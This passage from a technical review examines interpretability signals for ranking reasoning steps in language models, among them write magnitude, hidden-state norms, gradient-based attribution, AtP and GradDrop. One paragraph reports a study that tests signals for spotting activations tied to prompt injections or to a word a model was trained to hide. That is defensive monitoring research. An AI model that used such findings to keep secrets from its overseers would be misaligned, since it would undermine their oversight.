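where m⊥ is the part of m perpendicular to the stream. A write along the stream still has an indirect effect, because it makes everything added later count for less.

Raw magnitude is also biased toward late layers. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, measured the length of the residual stream in Qwen3 models and found that it stays fairly low for three quarters of the depth, then rises sharply. The attention and MLP writes that produce this rise must have a combined length at least as large as the rise itself. Much of a sum of raw magnitudes may therefore come from the last quarter of the network, where the fewest attention blocks remain to carry a write to other positions.

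*Locate, Steer, and Improve* omits normalisation from its equations and notes that high-level analyses often ignore it. Omitting it is harmless when explaining how the residual stream accumulates, but normalisation matters when judging an MLP's influence by the length of its write.

### Massive activations

The extreme values that Sun and colleagues traced are called massive activations. They are several orders of magnitude larger than typical values, but occur in only a few entries of the stream and at a few tokens. A 2024 paper, whose first author is also called Sun, had already shown that these "spike tokens" are almost always the first token of the text or delimiters such as full stops and line breaks.

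Sun and colleagues explain the size of the values by the way modern MLPs multiply two projections of their input. For an affected entry k, the write is approximately

write in entry k ≈ λₖ · ( s · h̃ )²

where h̃ is the normalised input, s is a direction that the affected entries share, and λₖ is a large constant. The square makes the write very sensitive to direction. An input nine times as well aligned with s produces a write 81 times as large. First tokens line up with s because they can attend only to themselves, so attention transforms them in the same way in every text. When Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary item in first position, more than 98% became spike tokens in every model they tested.

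The mechanism behind massive activations may differ between models. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an earlier 2026 explanation holds for only a few models. It finds instead that massive activations appear once a single entry of the MLP's input rises above a threshold, or in some models falls below one. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that they appear abruptly within one layer.

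A single spike token can dominate a step's score. Suppose a step has 29 tokens, and 28 of them have writes of length 10 in some layer. If the full stop at the end has a write of length 3,000, the sum is 3,280, and the full stop accounts for 91% of it. Not every full stop becomes a spike token, so two similar sentences can get very different scores if only one contains a spike. Taking the mean doesn't help, since the spike raises it from 10 to 113. Relative magnitude doesn't help in that layer either, because the residual stream's norm is still small when the massive write is added. The median over tokens stays at 10, and spike tokens can also be left out of the score.

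The model's longest writes can also carry almost no information about the reasoning step. At a spike token, a few huge entries dominate the length of the stream vector, so normalisation shrinks all the other entries almost to zero. Sun and colleagues found that the normalised vectors are then nearly identical across different spike tokens. Later tokens often attend strongly to these positions, a pattern known as an attention sink, but the information they receive hardly depends on the text.

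Training experiments confirm that the size of these values is a poor guide to useful computation. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models, changing one setting at a time, and recorded each model's largest activation and its perplexity (lower is better).

| Model | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 |
| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 1,848 |
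| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 520 |
| Extra output normalisation, input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 92 |

The largest activation varies by a factor of more than 130 between models of similar quality. Doubling the training text improved the model and halved its largest activation.

### What later positions can read

A write that survives normalisation may still have no effect on attention heads in later layers. In the standard model for these experiments, each head reduces the stream's 4,096 entries to a key of 128, so changes to the normalised state in 3,968 independent directions leave that head's key unchanged. A write in a random direction would have, on average, 1/32 of its squared length, or about 18% of its length, in the directions that affect the key. The values have the same restriction, usually for different directions. Trained models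 don't write in random directions, and many heads together can read more directions than one head can, but the length of a write doesn't measure how well it matches what they read.

Later positions cannot attend to what the last layer's MLP writes, so any score meant to estimate influence through attention should exclude that layer.

Among the models that Sun and colleagues examined, the last layer's MLP cancels the massive activations in Llama 3 8B, and the MLPs of the last two layers cancel them together in Qwen3 8B. The last layer's MLP write at a spike token in Llama 3 8B is therefore one of the longest in the network, but it has exactly zero fixed-text effect on anything after the next token.

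### Large contributions that change little

The fourth condition is that the target changes because of what later positions take in. Turner and colleagues' one-layer model shows how a large contribution can fail to change an output. They broke the model down into "virtual weights", each giving the strength of the direct connection between two parts, such as an input token and a possible next token. They distinguished each connection's effectiveness, an estimate of how much it changes the model's output probabilities, from its helpfulness, which is how much the model's loss rises when they remove the connection.

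The input token "IN" has its largest direct connection to the output "utions", a continuation that never occurs in the training text. This connection is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective ones from the same token, because other paths lower the score of "utions" so much that the connection barely changes its probability. For example, raising a token's logit by 2 increases a probability of 0.3 to 0.76, but a probability of 0.0001 to only about 0.0007.

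Turner and colleagues also looked at the MLP's own contribution when the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The MLP's output most strongly promoted "ATION", which is wrong, and the direct and attention paths each favoured a different wrong token. The correct "E" ranked first because it was the only continuation that all three paths scored fairly highly. In this example, the most useful part of the MLP's write, its support for "E", was smaller than its support for a wrong token.

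They regard ineffective or harmful connections as interference, a side effect of storing many connections in a stream with few dimensions. Training puts little pressure on the model to remove interference that barely reaches the output. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and a connection's effectiveness was a far better indicator of whether it could be removed than its raw size.

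Some large connections were useful, though. A feature for Chinese text connected most strongly to the beginnings of Chinese characters. These results concern fixed connections in a tiny model, not the length of MLP writes in a reasoning model. They make it plausible that part of a long write is noise that does the model little harm, but don't show how much.

### Hidden-state norm and reasoning

*The Tell-Tale Norm* contains the most direct evidence on vector length and reasoning, but it measures the hidden-state norm, which is the length of the whole residual stream. This can move in the opposite direction from write magnitude, because

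‖h + m‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖m‖² + 2 h · m

Adding a write of length 6 to a stream of length 10 can give any length from 4 to 16, depending on the angle between them. The late MLPs that cancel massive activations make very long writes and leave the stream much shorter.

Zhang and colleagues argue that reasoning adds a component to the stream that is nearly perpendicular to its ordinary content, so the squared lengths add and the stream gets longer. When they checked this assumption in the late layers of two models, the ordinary component had an average length of about 186 and the reasoning component about 117, with a cosine of only 0.057 between them. Their sum would have a length of about 225, roughly a fifth longer than the ordinary component alone.

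Zhang and colleagues then compared the hidden-state norm with the activity of reasoning features, which they found with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a small number of interpretable parts. Across four models, the rank correlation was between 0.84 and 0.88. Part of this agreement holds by construction, because the squared norm of a state is approximately the sum of its squared feature activations, as they prove. The correlation is also taken across layers, and both quantities rise steeply in the last quarter of the network, so anything else that grew with depth would also correlate strongly.

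Zhang and colleagues took states with unusually large norms in the last quarter of the layers and shrank them to a tenth of their size. As a control, they did the same to an equal share of randomly chosen tokens. In Qwen3-14B, shrinking the large-norm states severely reduced accuracy on reasoning benchmarks, even when it affected few tokens, while random shrinking did much less damage. They take this as strong causal evidence that the norm reflects reasoning.

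However, the intervention does more than remove information. Shrinking the state to a tenth of its length leaves its normalised copy unchanged, so the next block computes the same output as before, but that output is now about ten times as large relative to what was already in the stream. The experiment therefore shows that letting late writes overwhelm earlier ones is harmful at these tokens.

Long states may also be more sensitive because they tend to occur where the model's output has high entropy, meaning that several next tokens are plausible. In the last quarter of the layers, the norm had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.67 with this entropy. A disturbance is more likely to change the chosen token in these cases than when one token has a probability of 0.99. The damage could therefore come from wrong tokens at these positions rather than from losing information that later steps needed.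 Random tokens with similar entropy would have been a better control.

Zhang and colleagues also use the norm to improve reasoning, for example by choosing the candidate response with the largest total norm. They report an average relative improvement of 4.51% across their techniques and benchmarks. But the total isn't divided by the number of tokens, so it favours long responses. They acknowledge that the norm reflects several factors, including the task's difficulty and subject, and that a token's state can have a large norm for reasons unrelated to the reasoning features. None of their experiments ranks reasoning steps by their influence.

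### Norms as a guide to which tokens to inspect

Length-based signals have also been compared with other signals for choosing tokens, although for a different purpose. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied a method that translates a model's activations into short written explanations. Explaining every token takes a lot of computation, so they tested thirteen signals for finding the tokens whose explanations mention a threat, such as a prompt injection or a secret that the model is hiding. They ran the tests on 14 combinations of four datasets and four models.

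One signal was the norm of the residual stream at a token, relative to the median. Its AUROC, the probability that a relevant token gets a higher value than an irrelevant one, was above chance (0.5) in eight combinations and below it in six, ranging from 0.345 to 0.719. Relevant tokens therefore tended to have larger norms in some combinations and smaller norms in others, and the direction changed even between models on the same dataset. Anyone using the signal would have to find out which direction applies before trusting it.

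A baseline that used only a token's position and its place in the chat format (such as whether it belonged to the user's message or the model's reply) beat the best single signal from inside the model in 12 of the 14 combinations. The equivalent for reasoning traces would be a ranking based on step length, position and sentence type.

One of the best signals for finding a hidden word was the share of a state's squared length that lies in a few dominant entries. But in three of the four models trained to hide a word, this signal ranked a spike token first in every transcript, and the explanation at that token never mentioned the word. Such errors barely affect the AUROC because it averages over all tokens. When Torrielli and colleagues combined this signal with relative length, the top-ranked explanation was relevant in 59% to 77% of transcripts. Write magnitude could similarly have a good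 overall correlation even if the top of its ranking is useless.

These tests evaluated whether an explanation was relevant, not whether a token affected later computation, and they measured the whole state rather than MLP writes. They show how length-based rankings can fail, but they don't estimate how well write magnitude would find influential steps.

### The missing comparison

A brief search in October 2026 found no study that compares the write magnitude of reasoning steps with the effect of intervening on those steps, though a longer search might find one. For now, the case for write magnitude rests on plausibility and on studies of related quantities.

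Other signals that need no intervention have had such a test. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, object that attention and entropy describe how a model behaves at a step, not how much the step contributes to the answer. The same objection applies to write magnitude. Their alternative fine-tunes a copy of the model so that it becomes unlikely to write a particular step, while keeping its other predictions close to the original. They then give both models the text before that step, without the step itself, and measure

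step credit = | log-probability of the answer in the original model − log-probability in the altered model |

where the answer is the one the original model gives at that point, and the log-probability is an average over its tokens.

To compare the signals, Li and colleagues took 50 correct traces from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and deleted the steps with the lowest scores on each signal. They always hid the step that states the final answer, so the model couldn't copy it. Deleting by step credit generally preserved accuracy better than deleting by attention or entropy, especially when they removed a large share of the steps. The same procedure could test write magnitude.

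Write magnitude could also be checked against how far later steps' activations move after an intervention on one step, which Nikankin and colleagues measured. But this distance is also a vector length, so massive activations could dominate it, and a correlation between the two measures might then come from the same few spike tokens.

The result would also depend on the choice of intervention. Setting a step's MLP writes to zero changes the stream by exactly the length of those writes, so longer writes would tend to have larger effects whatever they encode. The same-length control described earlier would show how much of the effect comes from length alone. Deleting or resampling the step's text would be a stricter test of whether long writes mark influential steps, because write length doesn't set the size of those changes.

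## Multiplying a write by its gradient

Write magnitude ignores the target, and the gradient norm ignores what the model actually wrote. Multiplying the write by the gradient uses both. Let m be one MLP write and g the gradient of the target with respect to it. Because the MLP adds its write to the residual stream, g is also the gradient with respect to the stream just after the addition, so one forward and one backward pass supply both vectors. To first order, removing m lowers the target by

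g · m = ‖g‖ × ‖m‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Write magnitude keeps only ‖m‖. The gradient norm, which Nikankin and colleagues used at the input embeddings to rank steps, keeps only ‖g‖. Both drop the angle. Since a length can't be negative, neither can show whether a write raised the target or lowered it.

### An example with four steps

Suppose four reasoning steps each make one write, in a stream with only two entries.

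| Step | Write m | Gradient g | Write magnitude | Gradient norm | cos θ | g · m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | (0, 1) | **10** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (0.1, 0) | (5, 0) | 0.1 | **5** | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | (0, −4) | (0, 1) | 4 | 1 | −1 | **−4** |

Write magnitude ranks the steps A, D, B, C. The gradient norm ranks C first and B second, with A and D tied. Step A makes the longest write, but it has no first-order effect because the target doesn't change in that direction. D's write lowers the target, so removing it would raise the target by about 4. Ranking the steps by the size of their effect, whether positive or negative, gives D, B, C, A.

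Multiplying the two lengths without the angle gives 10 for A, 4 for D, 3 for B and 0.5 for C, which is the same order as write magnitude alone. The product of the lengths is an upper limit on the size of g · m, so a low value rules out a large first-order effect, but the effect can be large or small when the product is high.

The angle matters more in a real model because the stream has thousands of entries. Two random directions among 4,096 typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in size. With a gradient of length 1, a write of length 10 in a random direction would then have a product of about 0.16, while a write of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 would have a product of 0.5. Trained models don't write in random directions, but the angle can clearly outweigh a tenfold difference in length. We can check how often it does by taking logarithms:

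log |g · m| = log ‖g‖ + log ‖m‖ + log |cos θ|

If most of the variation between steps comes from log ‖m‖, write magnitude is a reasonable substitute for the product, and we could skip the backward pass on similar traces. If it comes mostly from the other two terms, write magnitude will rank the steps badly.

The product also deals with a problem that normalisation causes for write magnitude. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) studied video classifiers that aren't transformers but also add each block's output to a residual stream and normalise the stream before the final scores. The product is zero for a write that only lengthens the stream, because the gradient just before normalisation is perpendicular to the stream.

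### Scaling the writes of whole layers

*More Than Memory* (Yang, 2026) compared this product with interventions on MLP writes in Pythia-1B, SmolLM2-1.7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Each model had to answer a question about a fact in a text of about 8,000 tokens. The question repeats words from the fact in the literal version of the task and shares almost no words with it in the semantic version.

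Yang multiplied the MLP write of one layer at a time by a factor α, from 0 (removed) to 2 (doubled), without changing any weights. The target was the margin, meaning the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of a wrong one, averaged over the answer's tokens. To first order,

fall in the margin ≈ (1 − α) × (g · m)

so for α = 0 the predicted fall is g · m itself. Yang sorted the layers by what happened at the two ends of the range, counting only changes of more than 0.1. Removing an amplifier's write lowers the margin and doubling it raises the margin, while a suppressor does the opposite. In a calibrated layer, both changes lower the margin. The table covers the layers with a clear role for which Yang also computed gradients, counting a layer once for each task.

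| Role | Write removed | Write doubled | g · m negative | g · m positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor | Margin rises | Margin falls | 34 | 1 |
| Amplifier | Margin falls | Margin rises | 0 | 18 |
| Calibrated | Margin falls | Margin falls | 34 | 27 |

The product has the right sign for 52 of the 53 suppressors and amplifiers. This is not very surprising, because these roles include only layers whose margin moves in one direction as the write goes from removed to normal strength to doubled. The slope at normal strength will nearly always have the same sign as that overall trend.

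Because a layer's role isn't known in advance, the relevant accuracy is the one over all three roles, where the product has the right sign for removal in 79 of 114 cases, or 69%. Always predicting damage would also be right in 79 cases, but it would be wrong for every suppressor, while the product is wrong for only one. Nearly all of the product's errors are in calibrated layers. When a curve peaks near the normal strength, its slope there is close to zero and may have either sign, no matter how much the margin falls when the write is removed.

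Yang also tested how well the formula predicts the size of the damage, using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. On two sets of natural-language questions from the LongBench benchmark, R² was 0.796 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.791 for Qwen3.5-9B, with nothing fitted to the data. For the three models with full gradient data, it was 0.60 to 0.89 on literal retrieval but only 0.07, 0.14 and 0.64 on semantic retrieval. Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest value, but its correlation was 0.77, so the formula still ordered the layers fairly well, which is enough for a ranking. All these figures are for writes reduced to between 25% and 75% of their strength, and don't cover complete removal, where a first-order estimate has to extrapolate furthest.

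Length did much worse than the product at identifying roles. The median write was 0.40 times as long as the stream in calibrated layers, 0.33 in suppressors and 0.36 in amplifiers, with wide overlap. A classifier that used relative length to predict the roles of layers in a model it hadn't seen reached a balanced accuracy of 0.20, when guessing would give 0.33. Length can't distinguish suppressors from amplifiers even in principle, so the test is somewhat unfair. Length might still predict how large an effect is. A model that Yang fitted to norms, ratios and cosines in the stream predicted the damage with an R² of 0.95, but its fitting data included the same layers under other random seeds, so it could have learned each layer's usual response.

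Two further experiments controlled for length, the first approximately and the second exactly. In the LongBench test, Yang chose the three strongest suppressors using half of the questions, then halved their writes on the remaining questions. The margin rose by an average of 3.01, compared with 0.13 for random layers and −0.14 for layers with writes of similar relative length. This shows that writes of similar relative length can have very different effects. Because Yang identified the suppressors by intervention, it doesn't show that the product would have identified them. The second experiment rotated writes in Qwen2.5-7B toward or away from the gradient, keeping the lengths of both the write and the stream fixed. Rotating toward the gradient gave the higher margin in 99.7% of 720 comparisons on the literal task and in all 720 on the semantic task. Rotating in random directions gave the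 higher margin about half the time.

The same layer can also help with one task and hurt with another, which a measure without a sign can't represent. Across the four models, 60 of 100 layers changed role between literal and semantic retrieval (95% confidence interval 50% to 69%). Some changed role only by crossing the 0.1 threshold, but 20 layers had clearly opposite effects on the two tasks when Yang reduced their writes to a quarter of their original size. In layer 15 of Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, this hurt literal retrieval and helped semantic retrieval.

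Yang's experiments compare layers in retrieval tasks. The results may not carry over to ranking reasoning steps, which requires comparing writes at different positions in a trace. For example, the final layer was a suppressor in seven of the eight combinations of model and task, but its write at an earlier reasoning step can't affect anything after the next token.

### Tracing writes back without gradients

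A write can also be compared with directions other than the gradient. *RACE* (2026) projects each neuron's output onto the total write of its MLP, which shows whether the neuron supports that write, opposes it or is perpendicular to it. This projection needs no backward pass, but it describes only the neuron's part in the write and doesn't measure how the write affects the answer.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) extends the comparison to a target. Its method, UNPACK, runs the model once and traces the target token's logit back through the components that wrote to the stream. It first projects each write at the final position onto the target token's direction in the unembedding matrix, which gives each component a signed credit. This credit equals g · m for the logit if we hold the scale of the final normalisation fixed.

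UNPACK then passes the credit backward in proportion to each contribution instead of by slope. An MLP's credit is divided among its neurons according to how much of the write each one supplied, and each neuron's share goes to the earlier writes that activated it. If a neuron has a credit of 2 and its input of 5 came from two writes that added 4 and 1, those writes receive 1.6 and 0.4. An attention head sends a third of its credit through each of its queries, keys and values, so some credit also reaches other positions. The tracing stops at the input embeddings.

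Proportions become unstable when contributions cancel. If the two writes had added 4 and −3, their sum would be 1, and they would receive credits of 8 and −6. Chen and colleagues therefore divide by at least 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values, here 5.6, which gives credits of 1.43 and −1.07. These no longer add up to 2. However, the method's rankings fell to chance without this minimum in a check on 15 short texts.

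Chen and colleagues tested the approach in three ways:

- **Removing writes from later inputs.** They scored each component by the length of its write after multiplication by the input matrices of later MLPs. They then subtracted the write from the inputs of those MLPs and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. Within layers, the average rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.96 in five Pythia models. For the corresponding test on attention it was 0.72 to 0.86.
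- **Recovering known circuits.** Earlier researchers had used interventions to map how GPT-2 small completes "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". Starting from heads in that circuit, UNPACK found the expected type of upstream head in at least 95% of tracings, with a median rank of 3 or better, after Chen and colleagues left out the lowest layer.
- **Erasing input tokens.** On 300 sentences, they set token embeddings to zero in order of credit, from the highest down and from the lowest up, and measured the area between the two curves of the target's probability. UNPACK scored 0.085 and a random ranking −0.001.

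The first test is encouraging for signals based on length, because its score uses neither a target nor a gradient. But the score measures length as later MLPs read it, so it leaves out parts of the write that don't affect them. Length alone could also explain some of the correlation, as it could in any test that removes the write itself. And each layer has only one MLP, so the correlations within layers mostly compare attention heads.

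Having a target does not improve a method's score on the erasure test. Information Flow Routes, a 2024 method by Ferrando and Voita, assigns unsigned scores that don't depend on the target token. It got 0.084 on the test, practically the same as UNPACK. Either the target matters little for predicting the next word of a short sentence, or this test can't detect the difference it makes.

Chen and colleagues also found that components can get high credit without having any specific effect on the task. Components in the lowest layer got high credit for the "Alice" completion, and they kept it when the researchers removed the task by changing the text so that no name repeated. Heads from the known circuit appeared much less often in the tracings after this change. Comparing the two texts therefore exposed the misleading credit, but many reasoning steps have no such matching text.

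For long reasoning traces, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, use another gradient-free rule. The score of a contribution z to a vector y is

proximity(z, y) = max( 0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁ )

where ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. For y = (6, 2), the contribution (4, 0) scores 8 − 4 = 4. The contribution (0, −3) would score 8 − 11 = −3, which the rule raises to zero. The rule takes direction into account, but it can't distinguish a write that opposes the result from one that does nothing.

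Pan and colleagues show a further difficulty with tracing an answer back through written reasoning. When they applied an existing attribution method to Qwen3-8B's answers, the reasoning tokens received more than 90% of the credit, and the parts of the prompt that held the evidence received little. They therefore trace again, with the credited reasoning tokens as the new target. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) objects that a limited number of such rounds still gives the original evidence too little credit. In a ranking of reasoning steps, the same effect could favour the last few steps over the earlier ones they build on.

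### Still a local estimate

Even with the angle and sign included, g is still a slope at the current activations. A linear estimate implies that removing a write and doubling it have opposite effects. In Yang's LongBench tests, removal and doubling each had a clear effect in 32 layers across the two models, and in 20 of those layers they moved the margin in the same direction.

One reason is that writes aren't small. In Trędowicz and colleagues' video models, the median block moved the stream by 23.8% of its length, and the first block by 97%. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore average the gradient of the final normalised score along the straight path from the stream before the write to the stream after it. This needs no extra run of the model, but it corrects only for the final normalisation and assumes that everything between the block and that point passes the write on unchanged.

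*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the slope at one point with a secant slope throughout the network. It runs the model on the original text and again with the chosen tokens masked, then takes the slope of the line between each operation's two values. In the earlier sigmoid example, the slope at one point predicted a fall of 0.241, but the true fall was 0.306. The secant slope is 0.306 / 0.75 = 0.408, which gives the exact fall.

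Liang and colleagues prove that the resulting token scores add up to the measured change in the response's log-probability. The individual scores still depend on the method's convention of splitting the joint effect equally when two inputs to a product both change. In the earlier example of two tokens whose contributions are multiplied, each token scores 0.5, which is half the effect of removing it alone.

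DeltaTrace scored prompt tokens by their effect on Qwen3-8B's full written response, including its reasoning. On one deletion test, it did better than six other methods in 10 of 13 tasks. Its lead over Pan and colleagues' method was particularly large on mathematics problems (0.232 against 0.349, where lower is better). The comparison didn't include plain gradient × input, so it doesn't show how much the secants contribute.

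This approach would save no computation for a single reasoning step, because the run with the step masked already gives the effect of masking it. The backward pass only divides that effect among the step's tokens. The approach saves computation only if we mask many steps at once and divide the total effect among them, and then each step's score depends on how the method splits their joint effects.

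## Saturation, redundancy and cancellation: where gradients miss causal influence

A gradient measures only the effect of a slight change to a step's activations, which can be almost zero even when the step matters a great deal. The target may have levelled off (saturation), another step may supply the same information (redundancy), or the change may have opposite effects along different routes through the network (cancellation). Any of these can produce a false negative, an influential step with a score near zero. False negatives are harder to catch than false positives because testing the top-ranked steps with exact interventions exposes the false positives, but finding the false negatives requires testing all the other steps too.

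### Two steps with the same information

In the running example, sentences 32 and 33 both state the number 419,430. Let a and b be 1 when the respective sentence is present and 0 when it is gone, and suppose that

target = log sigmoid( −2 + 4a + 4b )

| Sentences kept | Input to the sigmoid | Probability of the answer | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 0.998 | – |
| One | 2 | 0.881 | 0.124 |
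| Neither | −2 | 0.119 | 2.124 |

With both sentences present, the slopes in a and b are each 4 × (1 − sigmoid(6)) = 0.0099. Gradient × activation therefore gives each sentence a score of 0.0099, about a twelfth of the true effect of removing one. This error comes from saturation, because the curve is almost flat at 6 and steeper lower down. An exact intervention on one sentence would correct it.

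Even exact single interventions don't reveal the redundancy. The two single effects add up to only 0.249, but removing both sentences has an effect of 2.124. Using the curvature at the starting point as well as the slope raises the estimate of the joint effect only to 0.099.

If a and b rise together from 0 to 1, integrated gradients average over a path that includes the steep part of the curve, and each sentence gets a score of 1.062. The two scores add up to exactly the joint effect, 2.124, but each is more than eight times the effect of removing one sentence alone.

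No single number per sentence can convey both effects. Removing sentence 32 has an effect of 0.124 if sentence 33 is still there and 2.000 if it is already gone, for an average of 1.062. Two independent sentences would also score 1.062 each if removing either one always had an effect of that size. The scores therefore don't show that we could delete one of the redundant sentences with little harm, but not one of the independent ones.

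To tell these cases apart, we need a measure computed on the pair, such as the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects. This difference is 1.876 for the redundant sentences and zero for the independent ones. A trace of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs, and redundancy can also involve larger groups, so we have to choose which groups to test. Sentences that state the same number are an obvious first choice.

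### Saturated attention

Saturation also occurs inside the network. In *AtP*, Kramár and colleagues found many false negatives among the queries and keys of attention heads. When only one key changes, the softmax behaves like a sigmoid, so that key's attention weight w changes at a rate of w(1 − w) with respect to its score.

Suppose an attention head puts a weight of 0.99 on one token. The derivative of that weight with respect to the token's attention score is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. If patching the token's key lowers the score by 8, the linear estimate is that the weight falls by 0.08, to 0.91. It actually falls to 0.03, and the head now reads almost entirely from other tokens.

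The head multiplies the token's value by 0.99, so the gradient still reflects what the value contributes. But it misses the key's role in making the head attend to that token.

The repair is to recompute the attention weights exactly, and to use the gradient only for what happens after them:

estimate = Σ (patched weight − original weight) × (gradient of the target with respect to that weight)

The sum for a query runs over the positions it can attend to, and the sum for a key also runs over all the queries that read the key. In the example, the correction gives the true change in weight, −0.96, instead of −0.08. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. When Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia-12B on a prompt to name Barcelona's country, the correction removed many of the false negatives among attention components.

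A similar estimate could work for attention blocking, without the second text that attribution patching needs. It would multiply the changes that blocking makes to the attention weights by the same gradients, using one forward and one backward pass. It would still treat the rest of the network as linear, so it would need to be checked against exact blocking.

### Redundant components

The clearest experiment on redundancy concerns components of small models. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained transformers with four layers and four heads per layer to either reverse or sort short sequences of numbers. Training sequences had three to seven numbers, and test sequences had eight to eleven. Each model has 20 components (16 heads and four MLPs).

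Ye scored each component by the length of the loss gradient with respect to its weights, adjusted for the number of weights, and checked the scores against the fall in accuracy from replacing the component's output with its average. The mean rank correlation was 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, where it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across ten models. Replacing outputs with zero gave similar means, 0.73 and 0.34, so the choice of replacement doesn't explain the difference.

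The errors on sorting varied by layer. Ye counted a head as overvalued if the gradient ranked it at least six places higher than the intervention did, and undervalued if at least six places lower. Across the ten models, 21 of the 35 overvalued heads were in the second layer and none were in the last. Of the 31 undervalued heads, 17 were in the last layer. Gradients were also more than three times as large in the second layer as in the last, so part of the gradient ranking reflects depth.

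Removing the overvalued components one at a time lowered sorting accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye concludes that these components are redundant with one another, and reports that joint removal lowers accuracy 14 times as much as the individual results predict.

That ratio overstates redundancy because it divides the joint drop by the average single drop. Removing four components that didn't interact would already do four times the average damage, so the joint drop should be compared with the sum of the single drops. Ye also removed just the top two overvalued components in each model, which caused an average drop of 25.4 points. Two average single drops add up to 6.2 points, so the joint drop is about four times what independent components would produce. The result varies a lot between models. In one, the average single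 drop was 9 points and the joint drop was 14, less than the sum of even two average single drops.

The high gradients of the overvalued components are a poor guide to the effect of removing one component. Because these components matter as a group, the gradients could be a better guide to the effect of removing several. Redundancy doesn't always make gradients small. In the sentence example, the gradients were tiny because the model was already almost certain of the answer. Ye's models got about 30% of the sorting sequences wrong, so their loss could still change.

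These results don't carry over directly to reasoning steps. Ye measured gradients with respect to weights, averaged over many sequences, while a step's score uses gradients with respect to activations in one trace. Ye's gradients also measure sensitivity alone, without multiplying by an activation. The models were tiny and were tested on sequences longer than any they were trained on.

### Cancellation between routes

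An activation can affect the target through several routes at once. Suppose one route raises the target by 1.00 and another lowers it by 0.90, for an overall effect of 0.10. If the linear estimate is exact for the first route but 11% too large for the second, the estimates are 1.00 and −1.00. They sum to a score of zero, so a modest error on one route hides the whole effect.

Kramár and colleagues address cancellation with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's additions to the residual stream. If one of two cancelling routes runs through the blocked layer and the other doesn't, the resulting estimate reflects only the second route. The score is the sum of the absolute values of these estimates, divided by one less than the number of layers.

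For example, the activation above could belong to layer 1 of a four-layer model, with its negative route running through layer 3. Blocking layer 3 gives an estimate of 1.00. Blocking layer 2 or 4 leaves both routes open and gives zero, and blocking layer 1 cuts off the activation itself. The final score is 1.00 / 3 = 0.33. GradDrop now detects the activation, but the score is more than three times the size of the true effect and has lost its sign. GradDrop is therefore more useful for choosing what to test than for estimating the size of an effect.

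GradDrop also requires extra backward passes: 48 for a 48-layer model, or about 25 if they share intermediate results. GradDrop and the repair for attention together make up AtP\*, the method in the paper's title.

For MLP neurons in Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three largest false negatives. To check whether cancellation had caused them, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect on the output by its overall effect. A ratio well above 1 means other routes offset most of the direct effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 for neurons with a direct route. The third neuron had no direct route, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

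A reasoning step is always in the position of that third neuron when the target is a later answer, because its writes can reach the answer only through attention. The ratio therefore can't be used for diagnosis. GradDrop can still help if some layer carries one of the cancelling routes but not the other. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts makes GradDrop less necessary, but ranking the steps in one trace involves no such averaging.

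Neither repair guarantees that every influential component gets a high score, so Kramár and colleagues add a statistical check. They patch random subsets of the low-ranked components and compare the results for subsets that contain a given component with those for subsets that don't. From these differences they calculate an upper confidence bound on the largest effect the ranking has missed. The check relies on effects roughly adding up, so it gives little protection against redundancy. If the subsets are small, two redundant components seldom fall into the same one, and each will seem about as unimportant as it does when patched alone.

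### Changing the slope throughout the network

The attention fix corrects for one kind of nonlinearity. Integrated gradients and relevance propagation are more general because they replace the local slope throughout the network.

In practice, integrated gradients use a limited number of points. With m evenly spaced points between a baseline h′ and the actual activation h,

score = (h − h′) · (average of the gradients at the m points)

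Each point needs its own backward pass. If the last point is the actual activation, m = 1 is ordinary gradient × (h − h′). In the sentence example, one point gives each sentence 0.0099, five points give 0.72, ten give 0.89 and thirty give 1.00, approaching the exact 1.062. Nikankin and colleagues found only a small gain from integrated gradients, but they used five points, which may have been too few.

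Relevance patching, or RelP, needs only one backward pass. It leaves the forward pass alone and changes the rules of backpropagation:

- At a normalisation step, RelP treats the divisor as a constant. The score of the whole residual stream then no longer vanishes just because normalisation ignores the stream's length.
- At an activation function, it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope. If a function has risen to 1 and gone flat by the time its input is 2, the slope is 0 but the ratio is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 recovers the output of 1.
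- Where the network multiplies two quantities in a gated MLP, each gets half the credit. If both are 1, each scores 0.5 instead of 1, and the scores add up to the product.
- In attention, RelP treats the weights as constants, so credit passes only through the values.

The rule for attention avoids the distorted slope of a saturated softmax, but it gives a step no credit for attracting attention. AttnLRP, a related method, splits the credit equally between the attention weights and the values.

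### A benchmark for components

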